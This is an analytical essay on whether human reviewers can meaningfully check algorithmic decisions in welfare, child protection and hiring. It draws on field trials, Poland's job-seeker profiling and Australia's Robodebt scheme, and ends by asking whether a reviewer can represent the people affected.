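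The evidence that taking an implicit association test first reduces reviewers' bias is weaker than the publicity suggests. The test measures unconscious associations by how fast people sort words and pictures. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants took the test first. Wilson and colleagues found that the effect of task order depended on the status of the job, but none of the direct comparisons behind the 13% figure was statistically significant.

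Unlike people with automation bias, these participants did not have to ignore contrary evidence to follow the recommendations. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so nothing in a CV showed that a recommendation was wrong, and following it did not lower the quality of the shortlist. Moderate bias would have become visible only over many shortlists, and each participant saw only one with that kind of advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether reviewers can correct a biased rule than of whether they can spot an unqualified candidate. The participants came from an online panel, and the largest group reported a small amount of experience in hiring or managing people. Professional recruiters might behave differently, though prior hiring experience made no detectable difference within the study.

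Neither hiring experiment measured accuracy in the way the detection calculation requires. Ben Green and Yiling Chen came closer in experiments on pretrial decisions, published in 2019. They asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants released before trial would fail to appear in court or be arrested again, and showed some of them a computed risk score. Participants predicted less accurately than the score, even when they could see it. They also responded to it unevenly, raising their estimates for Black defendants and lowering them for white defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise such findings as showing that predictions may help people improve, but that people still do worse than the predictions alone. However, Green and Chen's participants were not judges, and they worked from short written profiles instead of a hearing.

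### Better decisions in child protection

The best evidence in favour of human judgement comes from American child protection agencies, which receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial run in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers in the county discuss each report and send an investigator in roughly 30% of cases.

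For households selected at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that reflected how likely a child was to be placed in foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the household's past contact with the agency and used nothing from the new report, so the teams always had important information that the model lacked. They did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

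Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children through hospital records, which gave them a measure of harm that did not depend on the agency's own judgements. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index. Access to the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from an average of 0.17 per child to about 0.13, but this estimate falls just short of significance at that level.

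The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores, not by investigating more families or concentrating on high scores. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, those whose team had the score later came to less harm, although this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Teams with the score also referred more often in their notes to family structure and to how the new report differed from the family's history. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score reduced the effort of searching through old records, which let workers give more attention to the current allegation.

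The trial compared workers alone with workers who had the algorithm. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires the agency to investigate some reports whatever the score. Grimon and Mills simulated this option by supposing that the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They had to assume what would have happened to children on whom the workers and the algorithm disagreed, and they chose assumptions that favoured the algorithm. For example, they assumed that children whom only the workers chose to investigate would have been no worse off without the visit.

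Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, people with the algorithm still did slightly better than the simulated algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial thus gives reasonable evidence that people did better with the algorithm than without it, but only suggestive evidence that they did better than the algorithm alone. The simulation cannot show whether people alone do better than the algorithm alone, because its assumptions favour the algorithm enough to guarantee that it wins.

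The evidence on equality is mixed. In the simulation, following the scores alone would have led the agency to investigate significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did on their own. Giving workers access to the score appeared to at least halve differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to an error in how a statistical command handled their variables.

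The largest change was for Black children with below-median scores. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate them than other children with similar scores, but with it they investigated both groups at comparable rates. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children.

It is also debatable whether this was review, because the software did not propose a decision for the teams to check. The trial therefore provides no estimate of h or f. It supports giving a score to people who are already making a decision, which is different from adding a person to approve a decision software has already made.

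A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides a more direct test. In August 2016, the county introduced a similar tool that showed child protection hotline staff a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of foster care reached 18, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated. The fault sometimes made the system calculate its inputs wrongly, often by recording a zero where the family's record contained something else. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those that workers had seen.

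In one study, workers were less likely to follow the tool when it showed the wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), workers used their experience and outside information to send some cases for investigation despite low scores. Automation bias did not stop them from noticing that something was wrong.

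This result is more persuasive than one from an online panel because the workers were experienced staff making real decisions. They had also heard the caller's account and could look up the administrative records that the system had misread. However, most of the displayed scores were equal or very close to the correct ones. Workers resisted wrong scores more than right ones, but that does not mean they caught most of the wrong ones. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model should have calculated. The workers corrected errors in individual cases, and the study did not test whether the model's target, such as future placement in foster care, was the right one.

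### Recruiters who could search further

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they may ignore. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters considered the recommendations for 37,070 of these and skipped them for the other 21,695.

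Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity. They compared the candidates recruiters contacted with those the software would have contacted by taking the top of its own list.

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio of women's selection rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
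| Recruiters who considered them, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – contacts chosen from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – contacts found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters and software together came closest to parity, but the recruiters did this by choosing candidates outside the software's list. When they chose only from the list, their selections were more balanced than the software's own but slightly less balanced than those of recruiters who ignored the software. A benefits reviewer who can only approve or reverse a flag is more like a recruiter who chooses only from the list.

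Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software work better together than either does alone, but their study design cannot establish this. Recruiters decided for themselves when to use the recommendations, often according to the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy. The ratio used to measure gender balance compares selected candidates with everyone whose CV was online, including people unsuited to the job, so it depends on whether the vacancies are in fields that employ more men or more women. The software's selections were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters consulted it (0.710, against 0.699 overall), which suggests that the choice of vacancies explains part of the difference. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because the paper reports a gap of 0.063 between recruiters with and without the recommendations, but the averages it gives, 0.854 and 0.813,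 differ by 0.041.

Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters' selections on Jobindex became more gender-balanced at each stage, from viewing to clicking to contacting candidates. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters could not simply have counted the women on a list and added more. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention to each candidate was responsible. They did not measure whether the chosen candidates were good at the job or whether anyone hired them. The share of candidates who responded positively was almost unrelated to gender balance, which is weak evidence that the more balanced lists were no worse.

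### Why the results conflict

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while combinations did better at creating content. Combining the two tended to improve performance when people alone were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI alone was better.

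This standard is demanding because a combination can improve on people alone and still not meet it, as in Green and Chen's experiments, where participants did worse than the score they were shown. The later field studies do not clearly contradict the meta-analysis's average result. Grimon and Mills found a gain over people alone but no statistically clear gain over the algorithm alone. Kaya and Bogers found that the combination did better than either alone, but the gain was in gender balance rather than accuracy, and the study did not use random assignment. The experiments in the meta-analysis also used older AI systems. If newer software makes fewer mistakes on the same task, then to improve on it, reviewers have to be more selective about when they override it.

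Differences in information seem to explain more of the conflict than anything else.

| Study | Who decided | What they knew that the software did not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Hiring and banking professionals | Nothing about the applicants, by design | Biased advice still led to discrimination |
| Wilson and colleagues | People from an online panel | Nothing that showed a recommendation was wrong | Choices closely followed biased advice |
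| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child protection hotline staff | The call, and the records that the system misread | Staff followed wrong scores less often |
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of social workers | The new allegation | Less harm than without the score |
| Kaya and Bogers | Professional recruiters | Little about each candidate, but they could search for others | Closer to gender parity |

Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their models to the same facts that the professionals saw. A person with no extra information can improve on the model only by weighing the facts better, which people seldom do. The social workers in Colorado did not need to weigh the facts better than the algorithm, because they had a report that it had never processed. Grimon and Mills draw a similar lesson from Vaccaro and colleagues, who suggest that combinations work better when people have expertise that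 the AI lacks and know where that expertise lies. They also propose that designers might keep some information out of an algorithm so that the people using it clearly have something to add. This could backfire if those people then ignored the information, so the idea needs testing before designers adopt it as a rule.

Whether reviewers correct a mistake also depends on how easily they can check for it. A reviewer can check whose payroll record is in a file, but she cannot check a forecast that a family will be in danger next year in the same way, or tell from one shortlist that a system favours white candidates. The studies mostly fit this pattern. The Danish recruiters are a partial exception, since they reduced an imbalance they could not see directly, but they did so by looking at more candidates, not by detecting errors in the list.

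General experience appears to matter less than one might expect. The professionals in the European experiment did not prevent discrimination, although 44% of them had more than five years' experience in their field. At Jobindex, differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance. Skill may still matter, because an experienced person may recognise an implausible record that a newcomer would miss, but the experience has to concern the kind of mistake the software makes. Time pressure and accountability also affect how closely people follow software, and both differ between a laboratory and an office.

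In the benefits office, h therefore depends partly on what the screen shows. If it shows only the score and two lines of reasons, the reviewer has less information than the software and may overturn 5% of flags, whether right or wrong. She would then correct 5 errors and create 45, leaving 140 in total. If she could open the payroll record and phone the claimant to ask where he works, she might overturn 80% of the wrong flags and 2% of the right ones. She would then correct 80 errors and create 18, leaving 38.

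## Why does review become a formality, and what makes it work better?

To catch 80% of the wrong flags, a reviewer has to open payroll records and telephone claimants. If that takes 15 minutes a claim, the benefits office's 1,000 monthly flags take 250 hours, more than one full-time employee can work in a month. If the office gives the job to one person anyway, she has about nine minutes a claim, and a daily target for closed cases may push her to go faster. She will probably stop making the calls. This won't show up in the office's figures, because a skipped call usually ends in an approval, which looks like finished work.

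Paperwork and blame both push a reviewer toward approving the system's recommendation. An office may demand written reasons for an override but accept an approval with one click. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if its recommendation later proves correct. Suppose a reviewer expects five times as much trouble for a mistaken override as for a mistaken approval. If p is her estimate of the probability that a flag is wrong, overriding is safer for her only when p > 5 × (1 − p), so p must exceed about 83%. An office that considers a wrong refusal three times as bad as a wrong payment would want her to override whenever p exceeds 25%. Even a conscientious reviewer who estimates p well may therefore approve many refusals that her employer would want reversed.

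Reviewers may also lose skill. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites older research showing that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and erode people's abilities. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that in child abuse hotline screening, less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than did the decisions of senior colleagues who had done this work before the tool arrived. Newcomers may never have learned to decide unaided, although the veterans who stayed may have been unusually independent to begin with, and closer agreement with the scores does not necessarily mean worse decisions. But where staff turnover is high, an agency could soon have few people who have worked without the tool.

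### Poland's profiles of job seekers

Poland's job centres faced several of these pressures at once. In 2014 the government introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential", and the profile determined what help they could apply for. About a third of them were placed in the third profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that this group lost access to the regular programmes and that job centres had little else to offer most of them.

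The software calculated the profile from 24 answers. It took eight from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of possible answers so that people could not tailor their replies. A counsellor could change the profile but had to type a justification, and the screen displayed a warning that the system recorded every change.

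Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Nearly half of them had done it at least once, so many knew how. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the low rate partly to the written justification, which took time and could attract the ministry's attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts lack of time first and adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In 2014, each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. In 2015, 69% of the interviews lasted four minutes or less.

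An override rate of 0.58% could correct every error only if the software misclassified no more than about one person in 170, which is hard to believe of a questionnaire that counsellors completed in four minutes. In the benefits office, a reviewer with the same override rate would reverse about six of every 1,000 refusals. Even if all six reversals were correct, 94 of the 100 wrong refusals would remain.

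The override rate understates the counsellors' influence, because they also chose how to phrase the questions and which answers to tick. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead, and some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The counsellors therefore exercised judgement, but the job seeker could not see what they had ticked and could not appeal against the profile.

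Counsellors also could not see how the ministry had set the boundaries between profiles. Internal documents later showed that officials had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. The state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have defined the data that the system used, and the government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. Campaigners, auditors, the human rights commissioner and judges had created the pressure for abolition, while the counsellors' overrides had changed almost nothing.

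### Robodebt

In Australia, by contrast, at least one staff member identified the error early and said so. The Department of Human Services began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age's *crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the department divided a person's yearly income by 26 and raised a debt if the result did not match the fortnightly reports.

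Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Her tax record and her reports are both accurate. The error is in the rule, as it was for the fruit picker, but this rule also breached the Social Security Act.

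The department had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the figure reflected their actual income. According to a passage from the official inquiry that Self-Employed Australia republished, the software now averaged income automatically unless the person supplied other information that the department accepted. Compliance officers had previously been involved in such cases, and the new design was meant to reduce their involvement or preferably end it. The Canberra Times reports that recipients had to prove the debts wrong, often with evidence that was impossible to collect.

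While the scheme was still a proposal, an official drafted an email warning that neither policy nor legislation supported it, though the wording later became milder. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Her warnings went unheeded and she retired in 2017. Johnson (2023) reports that other frontline staff, speaking anonymously because they feared repercussions, later told the inquiry that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. Their recollections, given after the scheme collapsed, are weaker evidence than Taylor's messages from the time, but the two are consistent.

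Robodebt had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government still kept raising debts from averaging alone until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from Australia's financial regulator. About 526,000 people received debt notices. In 2022 the government set up a Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, under Catherine Holmes. The summary in the Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results. The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

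An officer with time to obtain payslips and permission to disregard the average could have prevented many of the Robodebt debts, case by case. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, took the report's key message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. That seems only half right, because Taylor was a human in the process and saw the problem. If the department had added 500 more officers and told them to apply the average, they would still have approved unlawful debts, though more slowly.

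### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green studied 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and material about risk assessment tools in American courts and child protection. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise the official's discretion and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that all these policies share two flaws.

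People cannot reliably do what oversight policies ask. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages organizations to add a token reviewer, and giving reviewers discretion often makes outcomes worse. London police, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

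Under the documents that call for meaningful oversight, reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that most officials can already disagree with the algorithm, but usually do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

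Green's second objection is that the reviewer's presence reassures the public and lawmakers, so agencies can adopt software that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. He argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it described the output as just a "second opinion" that a person would review.

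Reviewers can also become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they did not design, even if they also made mistakes. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed how officers had used it, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green accepts that the two officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's account, was wrong 96% of the time.

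Blame sometimes reaches senior officials. Wong (2024), in *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music*, reports that Australia's public service commission found 97 breaches of the code of conduct by 12 current and former officials, and named two former department heads. The findings came nearly five years after the government stopped raising debts based only on income averaging. Robodebt had also removed most of the frontline decisions that its designers could have blamed.

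### Is review at fault, or the way offices run it?

A natural reply to Green is that these offices never gave reviewers the conditions they needed to review well. The EDPS attributes many failures to inadequate implementation or lack of control over the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research focused on the limits of human cognition, and finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology also shaped what Polish counsellors did. If a counsellor has four minutes and fears her supervisor, her record is weak evidence of how well she would do with half an hour and some protection.

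Green expects better design to help somewhat but gives reasons to doubt that it can solve the problem. Agencies usually buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. They also want consistency from the software and flexibility from the person without deciding which should prevail. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for instance, allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld one sentence because the score had made no difference to it, but a score that never makes a difference has no use. Green also says that even perfect reviewers would make an unjust system harder to oppose.

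The child protection studies suggest that the first of these arguments is much weaker when the reviewer can look at a payslip or hear a caller's account. The last argument is a good reason not to treat review as approval of the whole system. But it is a weak reason to make review less effective, because the man with the wrong payroll record should not have to lose his benefit to preserve a stronger case against the system.

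Still, anyone who defends review by blaming every failure on bad implementation makes the claim impossible to test, unless they say in advance what good implementation would be. Sterz and colleagues, whose 2024 work the EDPS uses to define human oversight, say a reviewer needs the power to intervene, access to relevant information, agency and fitting intentions. These conditions are a starting point, but they are abstract, so a benefits office would have to devise its own tests for them.

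| Condition | What it means for the reviewer | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | She can stop or change a refusal | Enter trial overrides, check that they take effect, and compare the effort with that of an approval |
| Access to information | She can find the facts that would reveal a mistake | Give colleagues unlimited time with the same screen and see whether they find known errors |
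| Agency | She can act on her own judgement, even when tired or under pressure | Compare how many known errors she catches on busy and quiet days |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent wrong decisions, not merely clear the queue | Interview reviewers in confidence, and see what they do when a justified override would cost them a target |

Intentions are the hardest condition to test, because people know what they are supposed to say. A reviewer who lacks one condition gains little from the others, so the conditions also help diagnose why a review fails. Taylor had the information and the right intentions but could not stop the debts. The Polish counsellors had the formal power to change a profile but little time or security to use it, so giving them more powers would probably have achieved nothing.

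### Remedies at the reviewer's desk

An office can ask the reviewer to record her own decision before she sees the software's. Green cites experiments in which such prompts improved how people used algorithmic advice, though he lists the method among those that need further evaluation. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about software security, Ghanem (2026) explains that the order matters because a person who reads the machine's verdict first no longer makes her mistakes independently of the machine. Hiding the score would not be enough in the benefits office, because the reviewer receives only flagged claims and so already knows that the software recommended refusing them. The office would also have to send her claims that the software approved, and adding one for every flagged claim would double her workload.

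The office could measure reviewers' vigilance directly by planting 20 fictitious wrong refusals in the queue each month and counting how many they reverse. After five months it would have 100 cases, and if reviewers had caught half of them, their true detection rate would plausibly lie between 40% and 60%. That estimate is more precise than one from an audit that finds only 20 genuine errors, and it costs far less.

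However, reviewers may catch planted errors more easily than real ones. Ghanem proposes dividing reviewers' miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted errors. If the benefits reviewers missed 20% of planted errors but a careful re-examination showed that they missed 50% of the software's own, the ratio would be 2.5. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the reviewers share the software's blind spots, so their results on planted errors overstate how well they catch real ones. Ghanem does not report a trial showing that this measurement improves vigilance.

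Auditing only overrides may make review worse. The reviewer who cut the office's errors from 100 to 95 made 45 mistakes in 95 overrides and 50 in 905 approvals. An auditor who looks only at the overrides finds that almost half are wrong and tells her to be more cautious, but never sees the 50 people she wrongly refused. A random sample of 100 approvals would contain five or six of them. Green notes that some agencies require written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override, and he wants researchers to evaluate the practice. Poland's experience suggests that the requirement discourages overrides, with no sign that the few that remained were better. An office could reduce the imbalance by asking for a sentence of reasons for approvals as well as overrides, but this would slow every approval.

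The evidence for protected time comes mostly from accounts of reviewers who lacked it, such as the Polish one. A quota that allows 15 minutes a claim gives a reviewer time to make a telephone call, but it doesn't ensure that she makes the call or that anyone accepts her conclusion. An office could test cheaply whether more time helps by giving it to a randomly chosen group of reviewers and comparing how many planted errors they and the other reviewers catch.

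Sending fewer and better-chosen cases to reviewers would also free up time. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert a person when, for example, income records conflict with what the claimant declared. That would flag the case of the man with the common name, whose claim form does not mention the unfamiliar employer. Choosing cases by the software's own confidence score is riskier. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and output format. All eight agreed with human coders about 70% of the time. Yet a rule that sent every answer scoring below 0.99 to a person would have flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers, depending on the version. At those rates, an office with 10,000 claims a month would have between 90 and 4,100 to review.

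Disagreement between versions is also an unreliable guide to which cases need review. On 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same answer and the human coders gave another, so an office that reviewed only disputed cases would never check these. Yorke was classifying topics, not deciding claims, and no reviewers took part, so the exact percentages don't carry over to a benefits office, but the problem of confident, shared mistakes probably does. Reviewing a small random sample of the cases that the software treats as safe would at least show how common such mistakes are.

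### What no reviewer can fix

Even if all of these remedies worked perfectly, the fruit picker would still lose her claim under the three-month average. A Polish counsellor with unlimited time still could not have discovered that the formula aimed at fixed proportions. Experts who don't review individual cases can't help without authority either. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower results than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm.

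Green therefore proposes institutional oversight, with the main check before an agency adopts a system. The agency would have to justify the system in writing, and the rules would forbid some uses outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judging by published tests of its accuracy and fairness and by whether its data measure the right thing. People would decide alone when a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, while software could do most of the work when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In mixed cases, people would decide unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

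If the agency plans to rely on reviewers, it would also need evidence that they can do the job. Green suggests laboratory tests with members of the public, then tests with practitioners, and monitoring once the system is running. The randomised trial in Colorado shows that such testing is demanding but feasible, although it took 16 months and studied a tool in actual use. Robodebt would have failed at a much earlier stage. The department would have had to show that dividing a year's income by 26 gives what someone earned in a fortnight, and a few hundred payslips from people with irregular work would have shown that it does not.

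In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's consent. Leaders would have to answer for adopting a system, which the moral crumple zone lets them avoid. The review would also delay useful systems as well as harmful ones, and a council could still approve a bad rule.

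The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consult the main advocacy bodies before it changes the social security system. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms give individuals more protection but do little about the deeper structural causes. Green concedes that nobody has settled how to involve the public substantially in such decisions. If a benefits office published a careful justification of its three-month average and invited comments for six weeks during the harvest, fruit pickers might be too busy to respond.

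## Can a reviewer represent the people a decision affects?

An office that struggles to consult fruit pickers might say that its reviewers already look after them. Crootof and colleagues left open whether a person in the loop can stand in for other people, but political theorists have argued for decades about what representing others requires. They usually start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which defines representing someone as making them "present again". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin distinguished several senses of representation, each of which raises a different question about the person who claims to represent others. An ordinary benefits reviewer does well on some of these questions and badly on others.

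### Pitkin's questions

Authorisation is the process that gives a representative her position. Voters authorise a member of parliament and a client authorises a lawyer, but the benefits office appoints its own reviewer, and claimants rarely know her name. Claimants' part in electing the parliament that created the office doesn't show that she speaks for them in particular, because voters have the same indirect link to tax inspectors and prison officers. People affected by the decisions of a bank or a private employer don't have even that link to the reviewer.

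The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of accountability. A representative may have to explain what she did and why, or the people she represents may be able to punish her for doing it badly. Claimants cannot punish the reviewer, but her manager can. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane call this hierarchical accountability, in which a superior can remove subordinates, limit their discretion or change their pay. This power gives the reviewer a reason to care about what her manager wants.

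A reviewer can still explain herself to claimants. Mansbridge's example of pure explanation is the opinions of the US Supreme Court, in which the judges give reasons but do not take questions. A clear refusal letter is similar, and a telephone call where the claimant can answer back goes further. In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, Mansbridge says explanation usually works better than monitoring and punishment when the two sides have similar interests, as she and her senator, Elizabeth Warren, do. A claimant has no reason to assume that a reviewer with a daily target for closed cases has interests similar to their own.

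Symbolic representation depends on whether people accept someone as standing for them. Claimants may be glad that a person looked at their file without accepting that person as their representative. Managers may be quicker to see the reviewer as representing claimants. The philosopher Wendy Salkin describes how an audience can make someone an informal representative by treating her as one, for example by relying on her account of what a group wants. If a manager asks the reviewer in a meeting what claimants think of a new form and treats her answer as theirs, she has become their spokesperson, though she may not want the role or know that she has it. Salkin stresses that this is not authorisation, and the claimants will probably never hear about the meeting.

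In Pitkin's fullest sense, representing people means acting in their interests while remaining responsive to their wishes. A reviewer who notices that a payroll record belongs to someone other than the claimant acts in the claimant's interest. But she would have checked the record just as carefully if it had confirmed the refusal, because her task is to reach the right result under the rule. Pitkin also thought that the people represented must be capable of judging for themselves, and that their wishes must at least potentially matter. A claimant who learns about the review from the refusal letter has had no chance to say what he wants from it.

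The remaining sense is resemblance, which depends on whom the office hires. But even if a reviewer closely resembled claimants, they would not have chosen her and could not dismiss her. This need not be a serious problem. An article also called *Political Representation*, in the French journal *Raisons politiques*, treats representation as a feature of a political system, not of an individual. A parliament, a claimants' union and an appeals body might together represent claimants, with the reviewer playing only a small part. The office would then have to show who else represents them.

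### When shared experience helps

The office could recruit reviewers who have claimed benefits themselves. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, points out that representatives can resemble people through shared experience as well as visible traits, so a legislator with a background in farming resembles farmers to some extent. She argues that such resemblance is particularly valuable in four situations.

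Shared experience helps when claimants mistrust the office, because people communicate better with someone who has been in their position. A claimant who expects the office to use her words against her might tell a former claimant that she has been borrowing money for food. Shared experience also helps when interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that a group has not yet fully worked out or voiced what it wants. Few claimants have a view on averaging periods, but someone who had lived on harvest wages would probably see the problem with October as soon as a manager proposed averaging over three months.

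Mansbridge argues that shared experience contributes much more to deliberation than to adding up preferences, but a reviewer working alone at a screen doesn't deliberate with anyone. She may recognise a fruit picker's situation from her own life and still have to approve the refusal. The office would gain more from her experience if it invited her to speak at the meeting where managers choose the averaging period.

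In Mansbridge's other two situations, people have historically doubted a group's ability to rule, or past discrimination has left its members with little attachment to the political system. Seeing people like themselves in authority can help the group's members in both situations, whatever those people decide. An office that employed former claimants might earn some trust this way. But if the office kept a bad rule, claimants would trust it more than they should.

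Resemblance is also a poor predictor of what a person will do. In the early 1970s New Hampshire had the highest percentage of women legislators of any American state, but most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers who had little desire for a political career. Carol Swain, who studied Black members of Congress, concluded that having more Black people in office would not necessarily bring more representation of Black people's tangible interests. Mansbridge accepts that the main test of representatives is whether they serve the interests of the people they represent. There is also a risk that reviewers will favour people like themselves.

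The office would also have to decide which experiences count. In 1981 James Morone and Theodore Marmor ridiculed a law requiring "broadly representative" advisory boards by asking whether left-handers and redheads needed seats. Mansbridge replies that a deliberating body should ideally include someone to speak for each group that might add relevant information or perspectives. For the three-month average, that means people with irregular incomes, such as seasonal workers and freelancers, but not left-handers. Even when the office chooses well, attention to background can distract from whether someone is able and willing to promote good policies, as Mansbridge (2015) warns in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*

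The philosopher Iris Marion Young argues in *Social Difference as a Political Resource* that people in different social positions learn different things about how society works. Her argument doesn't assume that people with the same background agree. When people in one position dominate how a problem is defined, hearing from others can correct the bias. An official on a monthly salary may expect income to arrive regularly, and so may regard an average as a harmless simplification.

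But Young also insists that members of a group disagree, often about concrete policies, and belong to other groups that divide them further. Attempts to define a common identity tend to treat some members' experience as normal and silence the rest. A former claimant who lost a steady factory job knows what it is like to wait for a payment, but may not know what it is like to earn a whole year's income by September. She can therefore tell the office what she noticed from her own position, but not what claimants as a group think.

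### The case for an impartial reviewer

A defender of review could object that representation is the wrong thing to ask of a reviewer, since we don't expect a judge to represent a defendant accused of burglary. The judge owes him impartiality and care, and he would have good reason to object if she instead owed loyalty to the victims of burglary. On this view, a reviewer owes claimants the same impartiality and care, and it doesn't matter that they did not choose her.

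There are good reasons to accept the argument. A reviewer who simply followed claimants' wishes would overturn all 1,000 flags, including the 900 that are right under the office's rules. The office's money comes from taxpayers, and other claimants may need it. In child protection, the decision affects both the parent who wants the agency to close a case and the child who may be in danger. In hiring, an override that puts one applicant on the shortlist may push another off. No reviewer can promote all these interests, because they conflict, but she can try to be fair between them.

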